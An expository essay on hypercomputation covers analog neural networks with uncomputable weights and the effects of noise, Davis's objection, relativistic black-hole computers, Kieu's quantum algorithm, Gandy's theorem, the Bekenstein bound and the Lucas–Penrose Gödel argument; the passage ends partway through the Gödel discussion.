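With rational weights (fractions), the network is as powerful as a Turing machine. Siegelmann and Sontag proved this in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992), using about 1,000 units for a universal machine. Siegelmann later gave a count of 886. The network has no tape, so it stores the contents of the Turing machine's tape in the digits of its activations. It treats the tape as two stacks, one for the squares to the left of the machine's head and one for those to the right. A stack is a pile of symbols that a machine can read, add to or remove from only at the top. When the head moves right, the network removes a symbol from the right-hand stack and adds one to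 the left-hand stack.

### Storing bits in a number

A single number *q* can hold a whole stack of bits. The top bit contributes 1/4 if it is 0 and 3/4 if it is 1, the next contributes 1/16 or 3/16, the one after that 1/64 or 3/64, and so on. The bits 1, 0, 1 become

*q* = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375.

The network reads the top bit by computing σ(4*q* − 2) and removes it by computing 4*q* − 2·bit − 1. Both operations use only multiplication by constants, addition and σ, so the update rule can carry them out.

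| Code *q* | 4*q* − 2 | Bit read, σ(4*q* − 2) | Code after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.859375 | 1.4375 | 1 | 0.4375 |
| 0.4375 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network has recovered 1, 0, 1 in order, and a code of 0 means the stack is empty. To put a bit on top, it computes *q*/4 + (2·bit + 1)/4.

The code is designed to leave gaps. When the top bit is 0, *q* lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and when it is 1, *q* lies between 3/4 and 1. Ordinary binary fractions have no such gap. For example, 0.1000 and 0.0111 are close together although their first digits differ, and a continuous function such as σ could not cleanly separate all such pairs. Siegelmann and Sontag use base nine with only the even digits in their 1994 proof for the same reason.

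The gaps do not stop errors from growing. Removing a bit multiplies the code by four, along with any error in it. An error of 0.001 grows to 0.256 after four removals, which is more than the gap of 1/4. Suppose the stack holds five 0s followed by four 1s. After four removals the code should be about 0.499, with a 0 on top. With the error it is about 0.755, and the network reads a 1. A smaller error can also move the code into the gap, where the network reads a fraction instead of a 0 or 1. For the error to stay below 1/4 through fifty removals, it would have to start below about 2 × 10⁻³¹.

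### Real weights and free advice

A Turing machine can simulate any network with rational weights, because it can write each weight down in full. A real number can have endless digits that follow no rule. Ord describes one whose *n*th binary digit is 1 if the *n*th pair of a Turing machine and an input halts, and 0 if it does not. Suppose one weight in the network stores these digits in the base-four code above. Given a row of *n* strokes, the network copies the weight into an activation, removes *n* − 1 bits and reads the next, which is the answer to the *n*th halting question. This takes a number of steps roughly proportional to *n*.

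Siegelmann and Sontag showed that the functions such networks can compute in polynomial time are exactly those in a class called P/poly. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as *n*² or *n*³. Siegelmann explains P/poly by imagining a Turing machine with an all-knowing adviser. If the adviser could give one bit for each input, that bit could be the answer, and the machine could compute anything. So the adviser has to give the same advice for all inputs of the same length. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but the advice for length *n* may contain only polynomially many bits, and the machine must still run in polynomial time. In the example with strokes, there is only one row of each length, so one bit of advice per length is enough.

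The proof that networks and advised Turing machines match has two halves.

1. A network can use any advice of this kind. For each length *n*, the advice can take the form of a circuit of logic gates that gives the right answers for inputs of that length. A single weight encodes all the circuits one after another. A group of 16 units strips digits off the weight until it reaches the *n*th circuit, and other units then run that circuit on the input. All the other weights are rational and stay the same whatever the function, so the one special weight determines which function the network computes.
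2. An advised Turing machine can simulate any such network. In a run of *T* steps, only the first digits of each weight can affect the output, and the number of digits that matter is proportional to *T*. The adviser supplies those digits, which are the same for all inputs of a given length, and the machine does the arithmetic.

If the network may take exponential time, the special weight can encode an infinite lookup table that holds the right answer for all 2ⁿ strings of each length *n*. The network can then compute every yes-or-no function on finite strings, including the halting function in its usual form. Siegelmann and Sontag show that almost all of these functions need exponential time.

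Siegelmann and Sontag prove that units which multiply activations together, or which respond along a smoother curve than σ, make the network at most polynomially faster. They propose, as a counterpart to the Church–Turing thesis, that no reasonable analogue computer is more powerful than their network, apart from a polynomial speed-up.

Siegelmann extended the claim to physical systems in a 1995 article in *Science*, "Computation Beyond the Turing Limit". It introduces the "analog shift map", a chaotic system computationally equivalent to the network. She conjectures that the map describes idealised physical phenomena. In the worked example, removing a bit magnifies whatever is left, so digits that at first barely affected the code later determine what the network does, just as tiny starting differences grow in a chaotic system.

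### Noise

Siegelmann and Sontag call their network mildly robust because, for any running time, a small enough error leaves the output unchanged. But the error the network can tolerate shrinks exponentially as the running time increases, and the noise in a physical device doesn't shrink with it. The network also can't correct a stack's code the way it can correct a bit. If a bit should be 1 and the sum inside σ comes to 1.02, σ restores it to 1. But a slightly wrong code for a long stack may be the correct code for some other stack, so the network has no way to detect the error.

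Maass and Orponen proved in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* (1998) that arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce analogue computers to the power of finite automata. Their result covers networks of this kind as well as networks of spiking neurons, which send brief pulses. Real-valued weights with noise therefore give a network no more power than integer weights without noise.

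Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, reduces a network's computational power further. Most of its disturbances are small, but there is no limit on how large they can be. *Analog Neural Nets with Gaussian or Other Common Noise Distribution Cannot Recognize Arbitrary Regular Languages* (Maass and Sontag, 1999) proves that a recurrent network with such noise can't even reliably detect whether a string begins with 0. A finite automaton can do this by storing the first symbol. The noisy network can still detect whether a string ends with 0. In general, each function it computes reliably has some number *r* such that the answer for any string of at least *r* symbols depends only on the last *r* symbols.

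*A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, the conference version of the work, contains a short proof. Because the noise can move the network from any state to a wide range of others, there is some probability *c*, the same at every step, that the next state is effectively a fresh draw, independent of the past. If two copies of the network have read different strings and then read the same *r* symbols, one per step, their probabilities of outputting yes differ by at most (1 − *c*)ʳ. A network that must be correct at least 75 per cent of the time can output yes for one string and no for the other only if those probabilities differ by at least one half. With *c* = 0.01, the difference is below one half after 69 steps, so the symbols read before those steps cannot determine the output.

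This theorem is about strings of every length, so noisy networks can still be useful. If large disturbances are extremely rare, *c* is tiny, and the network may retain its first symbol for a very long time. An ordinary laptop also has finite memory and is, strictly speaking, a finite automaton. But the theorems remove the network's advantage over Turing machines. They also help the functionalist, because if a brain worked like one of these noisy networks, a Turing machine could compute every yes-or-no function the brain computed reliably.

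Siegelmann accepts that this sort of noise can reduce the network's power to that level, but points out that another sort does not. In her alternative model, the network receives only the results of tossing a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. Even with rational weights, such a network can exceed Turing machines if *p* is an uncomputable real number. It can estimate *p* by counting heads over many tosses, but each extra binary digit takes about four times as many tosses. It can therefore estimate only a few digits in polynomial time, and its power falls between that of a Turing machine and P/poly. A fair coin would give no advantage, because one half is a computable number. The coin is thus a slow way of reading an uncomputable number, and the model assumes that *p* stays exactly the same from one toss to the next.

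### Davis's objection

Noise would not affect a purely theoretical machine, but the American logician Martin Davis also objected to the mathematical claim. He argued in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004) that the networks produce uncomputable outputs only because somebody has already supplied uncomputable numbers. He had made the same objection in *Precision and Turing-computability* (2002), an exchange on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. A real number can encode any set of whole numbers, so if the weights may be arbitrary real numbers, "it is hardly surprising" that the network can compute any yes-or-no function on strings.

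Davis adds that computable real weights would give only computable functions. The square root of 2 is irrational, but a Turing machine can compute as many of its digits as a simulation needs. Siegelmann and Sontag say that one irrational weight is enough for their results, and Siegelmann writes that changing the weights from rational to real numbers is all it takes to go beyond Turing machines. Both statements are true only for certain weights, and a network needs an uncomputable weight to exceed what Turing machines can compute in unlimited time.

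José Félix Costa defended the model in the same exchange. He said that the network's inputs are ordinary finite strings, that the interesting result is the exact match with P/poly, and that he was not claiming anyone could build the machine. Davis replied that the weights are in effect inputs, regardless of what Siegelmann calls them. He objected to the subtitle of Siegelmann's 1998 book, *Beyond the Turing Limit*, but did not dispute that limits on time raise non-trivial questions.

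Siegelmann's 2003 article addresses the complaint that infinitely precise weights are unrealistic, though it does not name Davis. She compares the weights to physical constants. The planets move according to the exact values of their masses and the gravitational constant, though nobody can measure those values exactly. She also points out that a network never needs all the digits at once, because only a number of digits proportional to the running time can affect the result. A network could therefore learn each new digit of its weights just before it is needed.

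The comparison with planets explains how an uncomputable number could influence a physical system without anyone's knowing it, but not why the number would contain anything useful. Piccinini, who is sceptical of such appeals to real numbers, discusses this problem in *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation* (2006). A real number picked at random is almost certain to be uncomputable, so if nature's constants are real numbers, many of them might be uncomputable. But a network with a random weight would be no more useful than the machine that prints endless coin tosses. To solve the halting problem, a network would need a weight that contained the answers or something equivalent, and Siegelmann gives no reason to expect that of a natural constant.

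The point about precision also weakens her case. If only finitely many digits matter in a run of a given length, a network with suitable rational weights can produce the same outputs throughout that run. Siegelmann and Sontag accept that rational constants would give the same qualitative behaviour over any finite period, and that only the long-term characteristics depend on the true values. An uncomputable weight therefore affects only what the network would do over runs of unlimited length.

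Davis's objection is strongest against the claim that the network explains where extra computing power could come from. The network uses power already in its weight, as an oracle machine uses its oracle. Later work on the weights' Kolmogorov complexity, the amount of information needed to specify a number, supports this reading. Siegelmann reports proving with José Balcázar and Ricard Gavaldà that infinitely many levels of power lie between networks with rational weights and networks with arbitrary real weights, and that a network's level depends on how much information its weights contain. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) continues this work.

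But the objection doesn't make the model inconsistent. A functionalist who needs only a notional machine can stipulate the weight, just as Turing stipulated his oracle, but someone who wanted to build the machine would have to get the weight from somewhere.

### Networks that change as they run

Jérémie Cabessa and Siegelmann tried to avoid infinitely precise weights by letting the weights change over time, as connections between neurons do when an animal learns. They found that these "evolving" networks are as powerful as networks with fixed real weights, even if each changing weight is always a fraction or switches between just two values. A weight that takes the values 1, 0, 1, 1 and so on at successive steps supplies the same bits as a single number with those digits. The endless digits are spread out over time, so no weight needs to be infinitely precise.

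In a later paper, Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014) also allow the pattern of connections and the number of neurons to change, and the resulting networks have the same computational power. They state that they place no constraint on the updates. Davis's objection applies to this assumption. If the updates follow a computable rule, a Turing machine can simulate the changing network step by step, so the network computes nothing that a Turing machine cannot. Otherwise, the uncomputable information comes from the sequence of updates, as it previously came from the digits of the weight.

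Siegelmann suggested that a network could learn its weights digit by digit, but a computable learning rule applied to computable experience can only produce computable weights. Learning could therefore take the network beyond Turing machines only if the learning rule or the environment already supplied something that no Turing machine can compute.

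## Whether a hypercomputer could physically exist

A hypercomputer might be impossible because its description contradicts itself. If the description is consistent, the machine might still conflict with the laws of physics. Even if the laws allow it, the universe may lack the materials, time or starting conditions needed to build it.

Etesi and Németi draw similar distinctions in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*. They claim only that an idealised device could compute more than a Turing machine under one theory, general relativity. They set aside whether anyone could build such a device, given everything known about the universe. They point out that most Turing-computable functions might fail that standard too, because if the universe has a finite future, it will end before most calculations finish.

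### Accelerating machines

An accelerating machine, which does each step in half the time of the step before, is compatible with Newtonian mechanics because that theory has no maximum speed and no smallest length. In 2001, E. Brian Davies described a machine that builds a smaller and faster copy of itself, which then builds a smaller one still, and so on. Etesi and Németi conjecture that classical mechanics allows no device that can compute more than a Turing machine can, but Davies's machine looks like a counterexample if matter is infinitely divisible.

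A physical machine is made of atoms, and no signal in it can travel faster than light. If its first step lasts one second and each later step takes half as long as the one before, by the 63rd step light doesn't have time to cross an atom. The 145th step would last about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, which is less than the Planck time of 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Physicists don't know whether the Planck time is the shortest possible interval, but they expect present theories of space and time to fail at about that scale. By then the machine would have completed only 144 steps, which a laptop can do in less than a microsecond.

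### Slowing the observer down

Relativity suggests another approach, in which the computer works at a steady pace and its user's clock runs slow. *Relativistic computation* (Andréka, Madarász and colleagues, 2017) begins with a programmer who leaves his computer on Earth and flies off in a spaceship. The faster he flies, the more slowly his clock runs compared with the computer's. To fit an endless computation into a finite trip, he would have to accelerate without limit, which would kill him. Even if he were indestructible, no moment in his life would come after the whole computation. He would get a signal if the computer found what it was looking for, but he could never learn that it would not find it.

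A Malament–Hogarth spacetime, named after David Malament and Mark Hogarth, contains a path on which a traveller's clock would measure infinite time, and a single event that signals from every point on the path can reach. A second traveller can arrive at this event after a finite time on his own clock. If a computer follows the first path, the second traveller can learn the outcome of its whole run.

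*Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* takes a toy example from John Earman and John Norton that shows the definition is consistent. The example is the flat spacetime of special relativity with one point removed and all times and distances stretched without limit near the gap. A path towards the missing point is infinitely long, but an observer nearby can receive signals from all of it. Nobody thinks the universe has such a gap, but Einstein's equations also have Malament–Hogarth solutions that describe more familiar objects.

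### Etesi and Németi's black hole

Clocks run slowly near a black hole, so a programmer could try to receive every signal a distant computer might ever send by hovering just outside the event horizon, the surface from which nothing can return. Andréka and colleagues explain why this fails for a black hole that doesn't rotate. The programmer has to approach the horizon so slowly that the force needed to hold him up grows without limit and crushes him. If he falls freely instead, he avoids that force but crosses the horizon too soon to receive the later signals.

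Rotation solves this problem, at least on paper. A rotating black hole has two horizons, one inside the other, at distances

*r* = *m* ± √(*m*² − *a*²).

Here *m* is the black hole's mass and *a* is its spin, both expressed as lengths, with *a* smaller than *m*. If *a* is 0.6*m*, the outer horizon is at 1.8*m* and the inner one at 0.2*m*. Between the horizons, the rotation acts like a centrifugal force, slowing the programmer's fall by the right amount without rockets. Etesi and Németi use this to solve the halting problem.

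1. The programmer and the computer start together outside the black hole. They agree on a Turing machine, an input and a coded signal, and the programmer takes a copy of the machine's table with him.
2. The computer stays in a stable circular orbit and simulates the machine. If the run halts, the computer sends the signal. Otherwise it keeps working for ever.
3. The programmer falls freely through the outer horizon and reaches the inner one at a finite time *b* on his watch.
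4. If a signal arrives before *b*, he calculates from its time of arrival when the computer sent it. He then repeats the run up to that point with his own copy, to check that the signal is genuine.
5. If no genuine signal has arrived by *b*, the run never halts.

The programmer sees the computer work faster and faster as he nears the inner horizon. From the computer, his watch never appears to reach *b*, and his image dims for ever without disappearing. Neither has to fire an engine, because both move freely under gravity. If the computer can send two different signals, the programmer can also settle some harder questions, such as whether one given machine halts while another runs for ever.

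Only someone who falls into the black hole learns the answer, so Andréka and colleagues suggest that the programmer bring his family and his mathematician friends along. In the idealised geometry, he can avoid the ring-shaped singularity at the centre and may emerge in another universe, where he could repeat the experiment.

Németi and Dávid (2006), in *Relativistic Computers and the Turing Barrier*, argue that such designs should change how people think of the physical Church–Turing thesis. In their view, scientists accepted the thesis in the 1930s because they still pictured time as Newton had, as one universal clock. General relativity has no such clock, so Németi and Dávid think the thesis needs a new defence. They separate what general relativity allows from speculation about the actual universe, and most objections to the black-hole computer concern the actual universe.

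### Unlimited memory and energy

The orbiting computer needs unlimited memory as well as infinite time. A machine with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many configurations, so if it runs long enough without halting, it must repeat one of them and then loop. An ordinary computer with somewhat more memory could detect the loop, so the programmer would learn nothing that Turing machines can't compute. The orbiting computer must therefore keep adding memory for ever, which requires a supply of matter and energy.

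The machine must also never break down. If it has the same small chance of failing in each century, it is certain to fail eventually. The total chance of failure could stay below 100 per cent if the chance per century shrank quickly enough, for example by halving each time, but this would probably take ever more spare parts.

Etesi and Németi can reply that a lack of resources doesn't affect their claim about general relativity. Németi and Dávid also cite evidence that the universe is infinite. But even if it is, only a finite amount of matter may be within anybody's reach. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and if this continues, most galaxies will become permanently inaccessible.

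### Blueshifted signals

The effect that lets the programmer receive an endless computation's signals in a finite time also compresses the signals. Compressed light has a higher frequency and carries more energy, an effect called blueshift. If the computer kept a lamp on forever, the programmer would receive infinite energy before reaching the inner horizon. Etesi and Németi reply that their computer sends at most one short message, so its signal's energy stays finite.

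However, starlight and all other radiation falling in from outside undergo the same compression. Etesi and Németi rely on calculations by Lior Burko and Amos Ori in which the programmer would absorb only a finite amount of radiation and could in theory survive. Etesi and Németi concede that such energetic light might create intense showers of particles.

The blueshift also makes it hard for the programmer to tell when she has passed the decisive moment. *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014) calls this one of the most serious obstacles. She could wait for the sky to go dark, which happens when light from her home galaxy stops reaching her, but the radiation that arrives just before would kill her. Regular progress reports from the computer would kill her too. Using a watch and waiting until well after the predicted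 time *b* seems easier, but she can rely on the prediction only if the equations for an undisturbed black hole correctly describe the inside of this one.

### The inner horizon

There are good reasons to doubt that it is. The idealised solution describes a black hole that has existed for ever in otherwise empty space. In a real black hole, every small disturbance from outside grows without limit near the inner horizon, which turns the horizon into a kind of singularity. Physicists took this as a sign that nothing could pass through.

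Etesi and Németi answer with another of Ori's results. Although the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite at the inner horizon, the total stretching of a falling body stays finite. For a black hole of ten million solar masses disturbed a million years ago, a falling object would change in length by at most one part in 10⁵⁵. On this account, the programmer would not notice the singularity.

Predictability is also a problem. In any Malament–Hogarth spacetime, the state of the whole universe at one time doesn't determine what happens at the later event where the programmer gets his answer. Something unforeseeable might come out of a singularity and look like a message from the computer, so Etesi and Németi have the programmer check each signal against his own copy of the machine. The check can expose a false signal, but it couldn't reveal that a genuine one had failed to arrive.

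### Quantum effects

Etesi and Németi leave out quantum effects and admit that these may defeat the design. One difficulty is that the programmer's clock would need unlimited precision, because the later the computer sends its signal, the shorter the signal is when it arrives, with no lower limit. Etesi and Németi cite an estimate by Y. Jack Ng that a clock that runs for a time *T* cannot be more accurate than (*T* × *t*²)^(1/3), where *t* is the Planck time. For a clock that runs for one second, the limit is about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁹ seconds. A clock that runs for less time can be more accurate, so the programmer could keep switching to finer clocks as he approached the horizon. But if no interval shorter than the Planck time has any meaning, he could not detect signals sent after a certain point. He would then learn about only a finite part of the run, which an ordinary computer could have covered.

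Black holes also evaporate, according to Stephen Hawking's widely accepted prediction. A black hole of ten million solar masses would take roughly 10⁸⁸ years to do so, so the computer would still have only a finite time to work.

Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, examine whether any arrangement could avoid such effects. They define the "time advantage" α as the computer's running time divided by the time that passes for the observer. In flat spacetime an observer can gain an advantage by accelerating, as in the twin paradox. But quantum theory predicts that an accelerating observer finds empty space warm, an effect named after William Unruh, and more acceleration means more heat. For an observer who can survive temperatures up to *T* for a time τ, Borsten and Kim derive

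ln α ≤ π*kT*τ/ħ,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π.

This bound is far too weak to matter in practice. At room temperature, it allows an observer accelerating at more than 10²¹ times Earth's gravity to speed up a computer by a factor of *e* to the power 10¹⁴ in a single second. But this is still short of the infinite speedup that a hypercomputer needs.

Borsten and Kim then argue that the computer can work forever only if the black hole lasts forever. A black hole with the right kind of charge might stop evaporating, but several conjectures about quantum gravity imply that this can't happen. Alternatively, someone could surround the black hole with radiation at its own temperature, so that it absorbs as much as it loses. But the computer would then sit in this radiation too. At any temperature above absolute zero, a few particles have very high energies,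 and over an infinite time one will almost certainly destroy the computer. The computer's expected lifetime grows exponentially with the energy it can withstand, but is always finite.

They find the same flaw in anti-de Sitter space, a Malament–Hogarth spacetime with a negative cosmological constant. There the computer accelerates outwards for ever while the observer waits, and the warmth that the computer feels will sooner or later destroy it. (The actual universe seems to have a positive cosmological constant, so this design could not work here anyway.)

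A black hole with the maximum possible rotation or charge has a temperature of zero, so the computer would be safe. Borsten and Kim address this case with a "no-transmission principle" proposed by Netta Engelhardt and Gary Horowitz, which implies that anyone who tries to cross the inner horizon burns up. This contradicts Ori's calculations, which suggested that the crossing would be gentle.

The paper is the most thorough recent case against relativistic hypercomputers, but it doesn't prove that they are impossible. The no-transmission principle and the conjectures about charge are unproven, and there is no established theory of quantum gravity to test them against. Borsten and Kim also assume that the observer has a body. They mention an observer made purely of information, whom a machine could scan and transmit at the speed of light. No time would pass for this observer in transit, so the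 observer's wait for a long computation could be arbitrarily short. But that would not make a hypercomputer in flat spacetime, where there is no moment after an endless computation at which the observer could arrive.

### Kieu's quantum algorithm

Tien Kieu proposed in 2001 that a quantum device could solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, had completed a proof that no Turing machine can do this. Kieu's device would use a quantum system with one state for each possible set of whole numbers, where a state's energy is the square of the polynomial's value for those numbers. The lowest energy is then zero if and only if the equation has a solution. To find the lowest-energy state, the user starts with a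 simple system in its own lowest state and slowly changes it into the designed one. If the change is slow enough, the system stays in its lowest state, and a measurement reveals the numbers. But nobody can calculate in advance, for every equation, how slow the change must be. Kieu claimed that the user could tell afterwards whether it had been slow enough, because only the true lowest state could turn up in more than half of the measurements. Warren Smith refuted this in 2006 with small systems in which a wrong state turns up more than 99.999 per cent of the time. The user can't detect the mistake, and so can't trust the answer that an equation has no solution. Other critics objected that the device would have to control infinitely many energy levels with perfect precision.

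### How the proposals compare

The definition of an oracle machine is consistent but specifies no physical mechanism. Noise removes the advantage that an analogue network with an uncomputable weight would have over a Turing machine.

| Proposal | Consistent? | Compatible with a physical theory? | Buildable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle machine | Yes | None specified | No known way |
| Accelerating machine | Yes | Newtonian mechanics, if matter is infinitely divisible | No, according to present physics |
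| Relativistic machine | Yes | General relativity, but probably not with quantum effects added | No known way |
| Kieu's algorithm | No, a key theorem is false | Quantum mechanics allows such systems, but they don't solve the problem | No |
| Network with an uncomputable weight | Yes | Classical physics without noise | No known way |

Müller observes that existing proposals all involve something infinite, such as infinite memory, infinitely small parts or infinitely precise measurement. He adds that refuting them one at a time can't settle the general question, because someone might always think of a cleverer design. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) reports that nobody has shown any proposed hypercomputer to be physically realisable, and attributes this to the Church–Turing thesis. The report is accurate, but the thesis can't explain the limits of physical devices because it concerns what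 people can calculate by a step-by-step method.

The same work makes the better point that a physical system isn't a hypercomputer just because some question about it is undecidable. For example, Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that no Turing machine can decide for every idealised, infinitely large material whether it has a "spectral gap", a minimum energy needed to disturb its lowest state. Such a material would be a hypercomputer only if getting from one state to the next required solving an undecidable problem, and the theorem doesn't imply that it does. Every real sample is also finite, and a Turing machine can calculate how a finite sample of this kind behaves.

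### Gandy's theorem

A general argument against hypercomputers has to start from assumptions about all machines. Robin Gandy, a logician and former student of Turing, published the best-known argument of this kind in 1980. He proved that a Turing machine can compute whatever a "discrete deterministic mechanical device" can, provided the device meets the following conditions.

1. It works in separate steps, and a finite description of its state at one step determines its state at the next.
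2. There is a limit to how many levels of parts within parts it has.
3. It can be put together from parts of limited size, chosen from a limited number of types, and there is only one way to fit them together.
4. What happens to each part in one step depends only on a limited region around it.

The last condition is Gandy's "principle of local causation". He based it on the physical assumptions that no influence travels faster than light and that parts have a minimum size.

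The theorem covers machines with any number of parts, all of which can change at once, so it applies to much more than a person calculating with a pencil. Gandy also showed that if any one of the conditions were dropped, a device could compute functions that no Turing machine can.

The proposed hypercomputers all fall outside the theorem. An accelerating machine lacks either a smallest part or a maximum speed. A network with real-valued weights has no finite description. Etesi and Németi's computer may satisfy every condition by itself, but the programmer gets his answer only after it has taken infinitely many steps, and the theorem does not cover an observer in that position. The theorem does not cover quantum systems either, but Pablo Arrighi and Gilles Dowek proved a version for them in 2012, assuming that a finite region can hold only a finite amount of information.

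### The Bekenstein bound

Physicists have independent grounds for that assumption. Jacob Bekenstein argued in 1981, from the physics of black holes, that a sphere of radius *R* with total energy *E* can hold at most

2π*RE* / (ħ*c* ln 2)

bits of information, where *c* is the speed of light. An object with about the mass and volume of a human brain (1.5 kilograms, with a radius of 6.7 centimetres) can hold about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. It therefore has at most 2 to the power 2.6 × 10⁴² states that anyone could tell apart.

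If the bound is correct, no object of that size can store an infinite lookup table or a number with infinitely many meaningful digits. If such an object also moves between its finitely many states by fixed rules, a Turing machine could follow those rules from a finite table.

The table would have more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the bound doesn't show that anyone could build a computer that uses it. If the transitions depend on chance, their probabilities could be uncomputable numbers, which a Turing machine could only approximate. The bound also doesn't apply to an object that keeps growing, or to one that receives an endless stream of uncomputable input. Borsten and Kim use the bound to limit memory alongside their limit on time, but they need further conjectures to exclude exotic kinds of storage. The bound has strong theoretical support, but nobody has tested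 it experimentally.

The bound also applies to laptops, but people still call a laptop a universal computer because it would be one if they could keep adding memory. Someone might similarly call a finite device a hypercomputer because of what it would compute with unlimited resources. They would then need to explain which feature of the actual device would let the larger version compute something no Turing machine can. The feature that justifies calling a laptop universal is its ability to follow any program. No one has identified a feature of a physical object that would similarly justify calling it a hypercomputer.

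### The bold and modest theses

These arguments can support either the bold or the modest version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, a distinction Piccinini made in a 2011 article. The bold version covers every physical process, while the modest version covers only processes that compute a function.

Piccinini proposes a usability test, under which a process counts as computing a function only if a finite observer could use it to find the function's values. The observer must be able to choose the input, read the output, and know which function the process is supposed to compute without looking at what the process does. The observer must also be able to repeat the process with other inputs. Finally, it must be possible to build the device, and the device must be reliable enough to give correct answers.

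Random processes such as radioactive decay may refute a strict reading of the bold thesis, but they fail the test because their user can't choose the question. An analogue network with an uncomputable weight also fails the test unless somebody knows which function the weight encodes.

Andréka and colleagues present their black-hole computer as a challenge to the modest thesis. It starts with finite data and a finite program, and its programmer can choose the question and understand the answer. It passes much of the test if general relativity fully describes black holes, though repeating the computation would depend on finding another universe on the far side. If Borsten and Kim are right, it fails on reliability, because the computer won't survive long enough to justify concluding that a run never halts.

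The modest thesis looks safe for now, because no proposal comes close to passing the whole test. The bold thesis is harder to defend, and whether it is true depends on how it accounts for randomness and whether it requires exact or only approximate simulation. The test is also stricter than a functionalist needs, because a process inside a brain could affect a mind even if nobody could use it to compute anything.

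### How anyone could recognise a hypercomputer

No finite record of a device's answers can prove that it is a hypercomputer. If a sealed box answers questions about whether Turing machines halt, a user can ask it only finitely many of them, and some Turing machine would give the same answers because they are written into its table.

Cooper (2006), in *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect*, reports that Martin Davis drew a pessimistic conclusion from the limits of measurement. Davis wrote that a usable device for computing an uncomputable function would require "a revolutionary new physical theory", and that nobody could verify such a theory. He granted that Etesi and Németi's work raises an interesting theoretical question.

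One reply is that every physical theory goes beyond the data. Newton's law of gravitation covers infinitely many possible arrangements of bodies, and astronomers have observed only a few. The belief that a pocket calculator adds also goes beyond the data. Its owner has tried only a tiny fraction of the sums it can display, and a lookup table could have produced every answer so far. People still believe that it adds because they understand how it works and because that explanation is simpler than any rival. If the finite record were a decisive objection to hypercomputers, it would also be one to calculators.

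A patient customer can check any answer from a calculator with pencil and paper, but can't check every answer from the box. If the box wrongly classifies a machine as running for ever, the customer will eventually see the machine halt. But if it wrongly classifies a machine as halting, watching the machine will never reveal the mistake, because as far as the customer can tell, it might still halt later. Nor can any step-by-step testing procedure guarantee, for every possible box, that the customer will grow more and more confident if the box is always right and eventually lose confidence if it isn't.

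A box that also printed the number of steps a machine takes, whenever it reported that the machine halts, would avoid this difficulty. The customer could then check the answer by running the machine for that many steps. Any false answer would be exposed after a finite time, so the claim that the box is always right would be falsifiable in the same way as an ordinary law of nature. The wait might be absurdly long, because the number of steps can exceed the age of the universe in seconds. Tests could still never conclusively confirm that a machine never halts.

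A long record of success would be good evidence only if it came with an explanation. If a box settled thousands of open mathematical questions and mathematicians later confirmed its answers, they would have reason to suspect something remarkable, but the box might just contain a very good theorem prover. They would have to open it and find a mechanism that, according to a well-tested theory, computes the halting function. Etesi and Németi's design comes with such an explanation, so anyone who trusted general relativity all the way to the inner horizon would have a reason to believe the programmer's answer. The evidence for the theory would come from planets, clocks and gravitational waves as well as from the answers themselves. Davis was right that the case would depend mostly on the theory, but people can have good reason to trust a theory without checking infinitely many cases.

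## Whether brains do anything a Turing machine cannot

The case for conscious digital machines assumes that a Turing machine can compute whatever in the brain matters to the mind. No known device can compute more than a Turing machine. Some writers think the brain can, but they disagree about how. Zenil and Hernandez-Quiroz (2007), in *On the Possible Computational Power of the Human Mind*, found no generally accepted account of what the mind's "super-Turing" powers would be. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, writes that no mathematical argument that thinking is uncomputable is as generally accepted as the proof that the halting problem is uncomputable.

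### Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem applies to any formal system (a set of axioms and rules) that includes basic arithmetic and whose theorems a Turing machine could list. If such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, there is a true statement about whole numbers that it doesn't prove. Gödel showed how to construct one, called the system's Gödel sentence, which amounts to "this system does not prove this sentence".

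In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the British philosopher John Lucas wrote that Gödel's theorem seemed to him to prove that minds "cannot be explained as machines", and that almost every mathematical logician he had asked confessed to similar thoughts. Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

1. Suppose that some Turing machine prints exactly the statements of arithmetic that human mathematicians could ever establish. Call the corresponding formal system F.
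2. Mathematicians can see that F is consistent, because it proves only what they can establish.
3. By Gödel's theorem, if F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true and F does not prove it.
4. Mathematicians can therefore establish a statement that F does not prove.
5. This contradicts the supposition, so there is no such Turing machine.

Nobody disputes the third step. F itself can prove that if it is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The mathematicians' only advantage over F is that they know F is consistent, so the argument depends on the second step.

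Putnam objected that the program for F might be too long for any human being to read. Mathematicians could then be as unable as F to prove that F is consistent. Solomon Feferman, reviewing Penrose's second book in 1995, and others objected that we do not know our own reasoning to be consistent. History supports this objection. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to show that they led to a contradiction. Alonzo Church published a system of logic in 1932, and two of his own students soon proved it inconsistent.

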